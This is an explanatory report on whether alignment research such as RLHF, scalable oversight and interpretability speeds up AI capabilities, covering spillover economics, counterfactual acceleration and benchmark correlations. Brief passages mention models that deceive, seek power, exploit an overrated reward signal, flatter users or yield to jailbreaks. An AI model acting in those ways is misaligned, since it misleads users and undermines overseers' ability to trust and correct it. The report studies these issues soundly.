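# Measuring whether alignment research speeds up AI capabilities

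## Alignment research, capabilities research and knowledge spillovers

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm, while capabilities research aims to make them better at tasks in general, or cheaper to build and run. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgments of its outputs. It began partly as alignment work at OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT five years later, and it has since become a standard step in building commercial chatbots.

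The question is whether research meant to make AI systems safer has also sped up the development of more powerful ones, and by how much. Economists have spent decades studying a closely related problem, how much one firm's research benefits other firms, and much of their method applies here.

Alignment research and capabilities research are easier to describe than to separate. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) explain general capabilities through examples: a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its reasoning on typical problems, and its ability to make sequences of decisions in typical environments. They use "alignment" more narrowly than many writers do, to mean the branch of safety research that deals with hazards in the model itself, such as dishonesty or a tendency to seek power. The other three branches are robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations),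 monitoring (spotting hazards) and systemic safety (reducing risks in the system's surroundings). The wider sense of "alignment research" also includes parts of monitoring, since a developer who wants a model to behave as intended needs a way to check whether it does. "Safety research" is broader still, and most policy proposals of 2026 use that term.

### RLHF, scalable oversight and interpretability

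A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. This makes it good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering questions well or declining dangerous ones. Reinforcement learning can correct this. The developer gives good outputs a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* starts its short explanation of the technique with the problem that developers need a reward function but cannot write one by hand.

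RLHF avoids this problem by learning the reward. People see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each output a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which output people will choose. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give an even chance, and a two-point lead gives about 88 percent. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs. The developer usually adds a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because a model that moves too far tends to produce outputs that the reward model overrates.

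The same procedure can make a model safer if raters favour honest answers and refusals of dangerous requests, or better at programming if they favour correct code. Hendrycks and Mazeika single out this kind of training because users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences across summarisation, question-answering and code generation can amount to making models more generally intelligent. Capabilities researchers had reason to take notice when OpenAI published InstructGPT, an RLHF-trained predecessor of ChatGPT. Human raters liked the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters as much as those of one with 175 billion, though their preferences are a narrower measure than ability across all tasks. One researcher's note, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, recommended the work even to people with no interest in alignment.

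RLHF is limited by how well people can judge a model's output. A rater can tell whether a short summary reads well, but may have no idea whether a long program contains a hidden flaw. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to judge AI work that people cannot easily check unaided, often with help from other AI systems. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that a falsehood is harder to defend than to expose. Another approach breaks the task into pieces. For example, an AI system summarises each chapter of a book, and the rater uses those summaries to judge a summary of the whole book. Some of the people who built RLHF for language models regarded it as groundwork for methods like these. Such methods can also directly improve capabilities, because a better way of checking work is also a better source of reward for training.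 They help most on tasks where training was limited by what raters could judge unaided.

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. A model consists of billions of numbers set by training rather than by hand, and reading them doesn't explain its behaviour. Researchers instead record the activity inside the network as it processes text and look for patterns that go with a particular concept or step of reasoning. They then alter those patterns to see whether the output changes as expected, because a pattern can accompany a behaviour without producing it. Alignment researchers hope to use these methods to catch models that give acceptable answers for bad reasons. The benefit to capabilities is less direct than with RLHF. Knowing how a network does something may suggest how to build one that does it better, and designers of new architectures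 have cited work on "induction heads", small mechanisms that continue a pattern from earlier in a text.

### Knowledge spillovers

Economists treat knowledge differently from ordinary goods because many people can use it at once. A chip running one company's training job cannot run another's at the same time, but any number of companies can use the same training algorithm. Knowledge is also hard to keep private. Researchers publish their work and change employers, and competitors who see that a product works learn that it is possible to build. A knowledge spillover is a benefit that one party's research gives to others who did not pay for it.

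The economist Zvi Griliches, whose articles of 1979 and 1992 did much to shape how knowledge spillovers are measured, distinguished two benefits of other people's research that productivity statistics tend to mix. The first comes from buying improved products. Suppose a computer maker doubles the speed of its machines and competition stops it from raising the price. A bank that buys the machines gets more than it paid for, and if the price statistics miss the improvement, the bank will appear to have become more productive by its own efforts. But nobody at the bank has learned anything about designing computers, and Griliches regarded the apparent spillover as a failure to measure prices and quality correctly. The second benefit, a true spillover in his sense, occurs when one research team borrows ideas from another team's results, whether or not it buys anything. For example, makers of photographic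 equipment and makers of scientific instruments may trade little with each other, but they work on similar problems and can learn from each other's research.

RLHF has produced both kinds of gain. A law firm gains when it pays much less for a chatbot subscription than the service is worth to it, while a rival developer gains knowledge when it reads the InstructGPT paper and trains a similar model. The distinction is harder to apply when the customer is also an AI developer. If engineers at one laboratory use a competitor's chatbot to write their training code, their research goes faster, though they may have learned nothing about how the chatbot works. Under Griliches's distinction, this is the same kind of gain as the bank's from its computers. It could still speed up the arrival of more capable AI. Withholding a research paper might slow a rival who would learn from reading it, but it would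 not prevent this kind of gain.

Economists usually see knowledge spillovers as beneficial. A firm that pays for research captures only part of its value, so firms left to themselves do less research than would be best for everyone, and governments have a reason to subsidise it. Spillovers from alignment research into capabilities research may instead harm people who had no say in the research, if faster progress in capabilities raises the risk of catastrophe or leaves less time to prepare for it. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects "capabilities externalities". They do not consider capabilities bad in themselves, because a more intelligent model could avoid more failures, though it could also do more damage if someone directed it maliciously.

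Part of the ordinary argument still holds, because alignment knowledge spills over too. A company that works out how to stop its models from deceiving users, and publishes the method, makes its competitors' models safer and receives nothing in return. The same paper may also help those competitors build stronger models. Whether the world gains on balance depends on which effect is larger, and that is not obvious in advance.

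### The dispute over size

Hendrycks and Mazeika think the problem is serious enough that safety researchers should choose their work to avoid general capabilities externalities. Others think the effect is small, because few people do alignment research, they are not trying to speed up capabilities, and an extra contributor adds little to capabilities research when so many people already work on it. Some researchers agree that the effect is real but consider it worth accepting, arguing that nobody can make much progress on the harder alignment problems without first building and testing solutions to the easier ones.

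Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened anyway. RLHF was useful enough that somebody was likely to develop it eventually, so the harm of developing it early depends only on how much sooner it arrived. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, guessed that his own part in it and in early language-model training brought powerful AI closer by a few days, while critics put the influence of RLHF, through ChatGPT, far higher. The large number of people already advancing capabilities suggests that alignment researchers add little to the total. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude instead that safety researchers can leave capabilities work to those people and study the systems that result.

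### What depends on the answer

In the simplest case, a grant-making foundation has to choose between a project on collecting better human feedback and one on detecting anomalous inputs, so that an operator is warned when a model meets a situation it was not prepared for. Hendrycks and Mazeika present evidence that anomaly detection can improve without a substantial gain in general capabilities, which is harder to believe of human feedback. If spillovers are large, anomaly detection has an advantage that a comparison of safety benefits alone would leave out. The foundation can ignore spillovers if they are negligible, and fund whichever project addresses the more important failure.

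Whether alignment research speeds up capabilities can also depend on who sees the results. A laboratory that discovers something about how models work can publish it, share it with a few groups or keep it secret. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* counts who gets to see algorithmic secrets, and how soon, among the key decisions for projects that aim at very advanced AI. Keeping a result secret also withholds it from other alignment researchers.

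That document supplements Plan A, the main policy recommendation in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in July 2026. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, and all AI research becomes public. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that development would pause in the mid-2030s at systems around the level of top human geniuses, which would then work on alignment. The plan therefore relies on alignment gaining more from the delay than capabilities do. Making research public is meant to help, because a company that cannot keep a discovery to itself has less reason to pay for making it. Economists have long seen the resulting underinvestment in research as a problem, but Plan A uses it to slow development. Some readers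 objected that published ideas would still accumulate, perhaps until someone could build a dangerous system on modest hardware.

Other proposals would reserve a share of compute, the processing power used to develop AI, for safety research. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to aligning superintelligence, and Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan (2026) recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Interest revived in July 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter seeking the means to "pace" automated AI development. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) would respond to severe risks by moving resources from the most dangerous automated research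 to safety research or wider use of existing AI, but they do not specify which research should slow down.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, suggests that companies might have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities. The group expects regulators to find it very difficult to decide what counts as safety research, because companies know more than they do and most research will probably be a mixture of safety and capabilities. It would therefore have auditors check mainly that companies publish the work. A company that used the reserved compute for capabilities would then pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. The group would start by requiring at least about 5 percent for safety research, which is low enough to be tolerable even if companies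 used all of it for capabilities.

Publication does not remove the spillover. The group's projection assumes that the safety compute advances capabilities as much as spending a further 5 percent of total compute on them directly would. That is equivalent to one fifth of the safety compute, and it doubles the effective allocation to capabilities. The 5 percent figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured the actual spillover.

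By November, members of the same group were proposing to classify the work after all. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggested that companies regularly report how they divide compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed counting compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety, though they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. Applied strictly, their rule would probably count much work on RLHF and scalable oversight as capabilities work.

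Gan, an economist, has modelled what a regulator stands to lose by misjudging whether safety research also advances capability. In the model, a developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and the regulator may have to fix the shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. In the simulations, the regulator loses little by committing early as long as safety research does not also advance capability. If it does, the spillover changes the economic cost of the rule itself, and therefore which divisions of compute are feasible for the regulator.

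## Defining the effect to be measured

People who disagree about whether alignment research speeds up capabilities are often answering different questions. Some take the claim to mean that capabilities researchers use the results of alignment research. Others take it to mean that powerful AI will arrive sooner because of alignment research. Someone can also accept both claims and still favour the research because they think it helps safety more than capabilities.

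### Use and acceleration

A knowledge flow is the observed use of one body of research by another. Net acceleration is how much sooner a capability arrives than it would have without the alignment research in question. Suppose a company copies a training method from an alignment paper when its own engineers were a week away from an equally good one. This is a knowledge flow, and it may be recorded in a citation, but the company has gained only about a week. Acceleration can also happen with very little knowledge flow. If a chatbot's popularity leads investors to fund larger data centres, capabilities may advance faster even at companies whose engineers have never read an alignment paper.

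In simple notation, net acceleration is

A = T₀ − T₁

where T₁ is the date on which a capability arrives with the research and T₀ is the date on which it would have arrived without it. If a model first passes a certain programming test in March, and without alignment research no model would have passed it until June, A is three months. A is negative if the research causes a delay, perhaps by drawing skilled engineers away from capabilities work or by revealing a danger that leads a company to hold back a model.

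A also depends on which capability one picks and what counts as its arrival, since a model may exist inside a company long before the public can use it. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, argues that RLHF mostly makes systems more useful and does little for the abilities that would make them dangerous. If so, RLHF could have brought forward the first popular chatbot by much more than it brings forward AI that could cause a catastrophe. He also expects early gains to shrink with time, because without RLHF people would have underestimated their models for longer and spent less on them, but progress would have been faster once they noticed.

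"Without the research" also needs a definition, because the researchers would have done something else with their time. T₀ is earlier if they would have taken jobs in capabilities research than if they would have left the field.

Nobody can observe T₀. Doctors testing a drug can withhold it from some patients, but there is no second world in which OpenAI never worked on RLHF. Comparing companies doesn't help either, because they all read the same papers and hire from the same pool of people. A laboratory can train a model with and without RLHF to measure what the technique adds, but that doesn't show what other people would have invented without it.

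The argument over RLHF is largely about this missing date. Christiano thinks that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that the team behind ChatGPT would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good on its own. A critic replied that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up RLHF before ChatGPT was Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes the more general argument that advancing capabilities matters little if others would soon do the same work. More evidence about what laboratories did could narrow the disagreement but can't establish what they would have done otherwise, so a careful study would give a range for T₀ instead of a single date.

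### One project or the whole field

Suppose two alignment teams independently discover the same technique, and either discovery alone would bring a capability forward by six months. Each team's marginal effect is zero, because the other would still make the discovery, but removing both teams would delay the capability by six months. The essay *Shapley values* (2019) illustrates the problem with Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. If one of them had not, the world would still have had calculus from the other.

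The marginal effects of several causes can also add up to more than their combined effect. A good chatbot needed both a capable language model and a way of training it to hold a conversation. If lacking either one or both would have delayed the product by a year, then each has a marginal effect of one year, and the sum is twice the true total. Christiano made a similar complaint about large estimates of ChatGPT's influence. He thought that if the same reasoning were applied to Google's decisions, better chips and the existence of OpenAI, the effects would add up to far more than the variation there was to explain.

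The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint effect into shares that add up to the total. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds on arrival, taken over every order in which the contributors could arrive. With the two alignment teams, whichever comes first adds six months and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets three months. In the chatbot example, whichever ingredient comes first adds nothing and the other adds a year, so each gets six months.

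This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility for something that has already happened. A foundation deciding whether to fund one more project needs the marginal effect, because if another team will make the same discovery anyway, refusing the grant won't delay it. *Shapley values* argues for using Shapley values even in such decisions, since people who each maximise their own marginal effect can crowd into joint projects and achieve less in total. That argument concerns how funders should coordinate, and the foundation still has to predict what its refusal would change. A government that wants companies to move a quarter of their compute to safety research needs to estimate the effect of a much larger change than one project.

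A sample of typical projects could also give a poor estimate for the field. According to *A note about differential technological development*, mainstream research is less likely to have a large effect because somebody else will often have the same idea within months or years. More unusual research is less likely to speed up capabilities at all, but when it does, the speedup could be much larger. If that is right, a few projects may account for most of the field's effect on capabilities, and a small sample could easily miss them.

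### The balance between safety and capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose judging safety research by whether it improves the balance between safety and capabilities. They imagine a researcher who improves a model's score on a safety measure. They regard the result as a clear improvement if the model's general capabilities stay the same, but not if those capabilities rise along with safety.

Some researchers defend work of the second kind by saying it advances alignment more than capabilities. *A note about differential technological development* challenges this with a toy model in which some alignment work is serial, meaning each step has to wait for the one before, and the rest can be shared among many people. Suppose the serial work takes 25 years and general human-level AI is 26 years away. A project that brings such AI two years closer leaves only 24 years for the serial work, so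 alignment can't be finished in time, even if the project also completes all 900 researcher-years of the work that can be shared.

The conclusion depends on how much alignment work is serial, which nobody knows. If more researchers could always make up for lost years, the same project might be well worth doing. But the example shows why a ratio of safety gains to capability gains cannot replace an estimate of A. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster progress can itself worsen the balance between safety and capabilities, because if developers replace each generation of AI systems twice as quickly, safety researchers have half as long to work with each one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes tracking how fast AI advances overall and, separately, whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities.

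### Five channels

The most direct channel is the reuse of a technique, as when a developer uses RLHF to train a better programming model. Whether this is a knowledge spillover depends on who paid for the research. A rival that learned RLHF from OpenAI's papers benefited from a spillover, but OpenAI's own use of the method in ChatGPT was not one, because OpenAI had paid for the research. Both uses could speed up capabilities progress, so a study limited to spillovers between companies would miss part of A.

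Understanding can also guide other designs. For example, designers of new architectures have used research on induction heads, which is a knowledge spillover in the strict sense when the designers work outside the organization that did the research. Failures can be just as useful. Jaffe (1996) notes in *Economic Analysis of Research Spillovers* that when a firm abandons a line of research, others may learn that it is unproductive and save themselves the expense. An alignment team that shows why a training method fails could likewise save a capabilities team from trying it, and the capabilities team may then never mention the method in print.

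ChatGPT attracted a great deal of investment to AI, and if RLHF made the product better, some of that investment was an indirect result of alignment research. This is not a knowledge spillover, because an investor can respond to the product's popularity without learning how it works. It is also not quite what Jaffe calls a market spillover, in which a better or cheaper product is worth more to customers than they pay for it. But a knowledge spillover can accompany the investment, since rivals who saw ChatGPT learned at least that a conversational model could attract a mass audience.

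Trained people carry knowledge between jobs, including practical knowledge that never appears in a paper. Some members of OpenAI's alignment team went on to apply RLHF in the company's products, and former OpenAI employees brought experience of it to Anthropic. Jaffe counts movement between firms as a knowledge spillover, but Møen (2000), in *Is Mobility of Technical Personnel a Source of R&D Spillovers?*, found that this is only partly true. Matched records of employers and employees showed that technical staff in research-intensive firms accepted lower wages early in their careers and earned higher ones later. In effect, they paid for their training and later collected the return, so some of the knowledge they took with them was not free. Later research found that people who left multinational firms raised productivity at their new employers by more than their wages reflected, which leaves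 room for a true spillover. A charity that pays to train an alignment researcher who then joins a capabilities team doesn't get its money back through lower wages.

Finally, a safety test can become a capability target. GPQA is a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Safetywashing* (2024) recounts that its creators hoped it would allow realistic experiments in scalable oversight, because non-experts need help to judge the answers. Experts scored 65 percent, while skilled people from other fields scored 34 percent, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions, as a standard evaluation for the most advanced models. Developers who use the test without paying for it receive a knowledge spillover. This speeds them up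 only if the test helps them choose better methods than another test would have, and several other hard tests were available.

RLHF has probably acted through most of these channels at once, so a study that estimates each channel's effect separately and adds the estimates can count the same gain twice. For example, a better training method may attract investment because it produces a better model.

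### Choosing a unit

The outcome could be measured in citations, benchmark score changes, money, time or compute-equivalent gain (the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the improvement from a technique), but each of these measures leaves out something important.

| Unit | What it can capture | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Published work that acknowledges earlier work | Secret use, job moves, investment, and whether the cited work made any difference |
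| Benchmark scores | Better performance on a particular test | Abilities outside the test, the cost of the improvement, and how long others would have taken to match it |
| Compute-equivalent gain | The technical value of a method on chosen tasks | Substitutes that others would have found, and any investment the method attracts |
| Money | Extra investment or revenue | What the money buys, and whether it would have come later anyway |
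| Calendar time | The combined effect of all channels on an arrival date | Which channel was responsible, and how much safety improved meanwhile |

Confusing one unit with another can produce a very wrong answer. In *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, Griliches (1992) recalls his early study of hybrid corn, which estimated that the benefits of public research were about seven times its cost. Readers took this to mean an annual return of 700 percent, when the actual figure was about 40 percent.

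In the discussion of Christiano's essay, a critic estimated that ChatGPT had increased AI investment by about $10 billion, which Christiano at first considered unreasonable. The critic explained that the total, broadly defined, was $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano said he could probably agree to an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Their estimates of how much sooner powerful AI would arrive still differed several-fold, partly because the critic thought this money would go more directly into building it than most AI investment does. Christiano had also suggested asking how much sooner ChatGPT made investment happen, since some of the money would have come later without it.

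Calendar time is the most useful unit for someone worried about having too little time to prepare for powerful AI, but it is the hardest to estimate because it requires a value for T₀. Citations and compute-equivalent gains are easier to measure and can serve as evidence about the size of A, as long as they are not reported as A itself.

### From capabilities to safety

Capabilities research can also advance safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of pretraining, the initial training of a model on a large body of data, which improves accuracy as well as several measures of robustness and monitoring. Capable AI systems can also help do safety research. Chan and colleagues found little data on whether such help raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams, and suspect that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure.

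A study that ignores how capabilities advances enable alignment research can get the direction of causation wrong. Suppose a new generation of models makes many alignment experiments possible, and the number of alignment papers rises just before capabilities improve again. The papers might appear to have caused the improvement when both followed from the earlier advance. Counting the links between two fields without recording their direction has the same weakness.

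A study published in September 2026 looked at how much safety research depends on capabilities. Its author collected 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, using three annual reviews of technical AI safety, and had a language model score how far the central result of each depended on advanced AI. "Safety" here covers more than alignment, including work on security. The scale had four points:

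1. The result did not depend on experiments with AI models.
2. Models behind the frontier, meaning less capable than the best available at the time, were enough.
3. Stronger models materially improved the work, but the central result also held with weaker ones.
4. The central result required capabilities or access found only at the frontier.

The classifier scored 477 of the contributions and had too little evidence to score the other 44. It rated only 13 (2.7 percent) as dependent on frontier models and another 32.9 percent as assisted by stronger models. The remaining 64.4 percent scored 1 or 2. Dependence varied widely by subject. About 86 percent of interpretability papers scored 1 or 2, whereas most papers on evaluations and benchmarks had benefited from stronger models.

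Highly cited papers depended more on capable models. Among papers in the top quarter by citations per year, 7.3 percent required frontier models and 47.9 percent benefited from stronger ones. This might mean that better models lead to more important safety research, but frontier laboratories also wrote 52 percent of the highly cited papers, compared with 36 percent of all papers whose affiliation was known. Their work may attract citations for other reasons, such as the laboratories' prominence.

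The author calls all of these results descriptive and does not claim to estimate the causal effect of capabilities progress. The scores are also approximate. When the author scored ten papers by hand, the classifier agreed on five and was one point off on the others, usually too high. All five disagreements were about whether a paper belonged in category 2 or 3, so the 32.9 percent figure is more likely to be too high than too low. The data also exclude unpublished work inside frontier laboratories, where dependence on the best models is probably greatest.

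Safety research with a low score may still have depended on advances in capabilities. A 2024 paper on defending models against unforeseen failures scored 2 because it used Llama-2-7B-chat and other models well behind the frontier. But Llama 2 had been released only the year before and was a product of earlier capabilities research.

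## Sorting research into alignment and capabilities

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often capabilities papers cite alignment papers. Her sample contains 500 alignment papers, which capabilities papers cite 4 times each on average. It also contains 50 capabilities papers that she mislabelled as alignment, which capabilities papers cite 40 times each on average. Each group has 2,000 citations, so she divides 4,000 citations by 550 papers and reports a mean of 7.3. The mislabelled papers are nine percent of her sample, but they nearly double the result.

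She could also make the opposite error. Suppose 20 of the 500 alignment papers have 60 citations each because capabilities researchers found them useful, and she leaves them out because they look like capabilities work. Without the 50 mislabelled papers, she would then have 480 papers with 800 citations, a mean of 1.7 each. Errors like these are unlikely to cancel out, because the papers that capabilities researchers use heavily are often the hardest to label, as with RLHF.

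There are at least six ways to decide which papers count as which.

| Basis for the label | Strength | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' stated aims | Reflects what the research was meant to do | Authors may benefit from calling their work safety research |
| Team or funder | Quick to apply, and can cover unpublished work | Counts everything a safety team produces and misses alignment work done elsewhere |
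| Keywords and venues | Cheap, repeatable, and practical for 100,000 papers | Many terms have several meanings, and their use changes over time |
| Expert labels | Experts can read the whole paper and judge its context | Slow, and open to hindsight about what the work led to |
| Language-model classifiers | Apply one written definition to thousands of abstracts | Repeat any flaw in the definition, and depend on how authors present the work |
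| Measured effect | Tests what a method does, whatever its authors call it | Can define the spillover out of existence |

### Aims and affiliations

Alignment research differs from capabilities research mainly in its purpose, so sorting can start with authors' stated aims, though authors have reasons to describe these selectively. *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren and colleagues, uses the term for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. It says that researchers may do this to appeal to grant-makers, and that companies may do it to appear responsible.

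They also describe "safety by association", in which people treat anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research. Some of this work would pass for ordinary capabilities research with different authors and slightly different framing. A study that sorts papers by team will also count such work as safety research.

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask authors for more than a label. Their "x-risk sheet" is a questionnaire about how a piece of research affects existential risk, meaning the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. Eight of its 15 questions concern how the work might reduce that risk, and six concern the balance between safety and capabilities. In that second part, authors explain why their work improves safety more than capabilities, and then name a way in which it could hasten capabilities or existential risks. They also tick a box if any of the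 following is true:

- The work advances tasks that capabilities researchers already study.
- It helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness or carrying out clear instructions.
- In people, the ability it concerns goes with general cognitive ability or educational attainment.
- It improves safety along with other capabilities, or as a consequence of improving them.

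No single tick is meant to be decisive. RLHF on a broad range of tasks would probably earn several.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, a 2021 paper they wrote with others. The paper introduced 25 text adventure games with labels for the morality of each action, and a method for making AI players behave less immorally. In the sheet, they describe the paper as focused solely on safety. They also disclose that the team modified a popular software library to make the language model GPT-2 generate text faster, and concede that this contributes to capabilities research.

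They left the box for general goals unticked, although its list includes efficiency, because they considered the change a minor part of the work and other tools already offered similar speedups. Whether the box gets a tick therefore depends here on a judgement about what would have happened anyway.

The questionnaire's designers made a similar choice for a paper on anomaly detection. They acknowledged that it could contribute to active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples it learns from, but left the same box unticked because there had been little crossover so far. Counting only the ticks would miss both disclosures, so the written answers are better evidence. Researchers competing for a grant may disclose less than the designers did.

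### Keywords, experts and language models

Reading statements of purpose is slow, so a study of a whole field usually begins with a keyword search. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied how much researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together. It searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, taken from surveys of the two fields.

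In a test on 225 papers (75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither), the keyword search found 90.7 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but its false-positive rates were 41.3 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. The high rate for safety isn't surprising, since the safety terms include "testing", "validation" and "human feedback", which papers on other topics also use.

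False positives make up a larger share of a sample when the papers being sought are rare. Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 papers are about alignment, and a filter accepts 90 percent of them and 5 percent of the rest. It will accept 2,700 alignment papers and 4,850 others, so almost two thirds of the sample will not be about alignment.

In the full collection, Roytburg and Miller's keywords accepted 11,831 papers, or about 12 percent. A false-positive rate of 41 percent would have accepted far more, so the test can't have reproduced the conditions of the real search. Researchers who want to correct for a filter's errors should test it on a random sample of the papers it will sort, using the same text it will search.

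Roytburg and Miller then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each remaining paper by whether its main topic was safety or ethics, based on its title and abstract. This left 6,442 papers. Two annotators checked 120 of the model's classifications. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113, and they agreed with each other on 111.

The paper reports the agreement between the annotators as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that is simply 111 divided by 120. Kappa is supposed to remove the agreement that chance would produce:

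κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the annotators would have agreed on half of the papers by chance, kappa would be 0.85, which is still high. However, every paper in this check had already passed the keyword search, so the check doesn't measure how many relevant papers the search missed.

A study of spillovers would also need a different prompt. Roytburg and Miller used a model to classify papers as safety, ethics or neither, with no category for capabilities. Their safety keywords include "scalable oversight" and "process supervision" (feedback on each step of a model's reasoning). According to *Safetywashing*, researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight" for this kind of feedback when it improves performance in mathematics. A paper on such a method could pass both filters if its abstract used alignment vocabulary.

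Language models are also less reliable on finer questions. The classifier in the study of 521 safety contributions matched its author's score on only five out of ten papers. Experts can read beyond the abstract, but hindsight can bias them. Someone who knows that RLHF led to ChatGPT may see the original work as capabilities research, whatever its authors intended in 2017. Hiding authors' names and later citations would reduce this bias, though experts will still recognise the most famous papers.

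### Sorting by measured effect

The alternative is to ignore what people say about research and measure what it does. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how a new method changes a safety score and how it changes standard capability scores, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet. *Safetywashing* measures something different, namely which safety benchmarks rise and fall with general capability across existing models. The procedure for language models has four steps:

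1. Score many models on capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used 12, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and analysed 26 chat models separately from 27 base models (models without training to follow instructions or hold a conversation). They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Extract one common capability score. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is the sum of its rescaled results multiplied by those weights. For chat models, this single score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variance in the results.
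3. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that higher always means safer.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two scores, which compares how they rank the models. Identical rankings give 100 percent and opposite rankings give −100 percent. With five models, swapping two neighbours in otherwise identical rankings gives 90 percent.

The results for chat models covered almost the whole possible range.

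| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in scalable oversight experiments) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
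| Human jailbreaks | Resisting human-written tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 40 percent low. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely reflect general capability and training compute. WMDP's negative result follows almost directly from its design, because a model loses points for knowing more. Small differences in design can also change the correlation a great deal. For the bias test BBQ, it was −37.3 percent on questions too ambiguous to answer and 76.8 percent on questions that supplied the missing information.

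These figures date from 2024 and describe models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. They also describe benchmarks, so a high correlation doesn't show that alignment research made any model more capable. Larger models with more training data tend to do better on most tests, including tests of truthfulness and ethics. Training compute alone had a correlation of 83.1 percent with TruthfulQA scores. If anything, this suggests that capabilities research raises safety scores.

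The correlation doesn't show what a particular technique does either. If a new training method added ten points to every model's truthfulness score without changing its capability score, the models would keep the same ranking, so the correlation would not change. It would also stay the same if the method raised every model's capability score by an equal amount.

Anomaly detection is a real example of progress on a correlated measure. More accurate image models are usually better at it, but Hendrycks and Mazeika found that it can also improve separately. The Brier score, which measures the quality of a model's probability estimates, is another such measure. It combines calibration (whether answers given with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time) with a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. *Safetywashing* finds a correlation of 95.5 percent between this score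 and accuracy across chat models. But comparing two calibration methods on the same model may still show which one improves calibration.

A low correlation does not rule out spillovers, because capabilities researchers may reuse a technique that its inventors tested only on jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues also left out transparency research, which includes much of interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

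A more basic problem arises if a study of spillovers chooses its sample by measured effect on capabilities. *Safetywashing* proposes defining safety research by goals that are empirically separable from general capability advances. That rule may be sensible for a funder, but if every alignment project that improves capabilities is reclassified as capabilities research, the remaining projects have no spillover by definition. Larsen and Dean's strict rule for capabilities compute would have the same result. It is better to label research by what its authors appeared to be trying to do when it was published, and then measure its effect on capabilities.

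### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

Later studies support the claim that some safety benchmarks track capability, but they suggest that the individual correlations are less dependable. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests of the same safety concept. The relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

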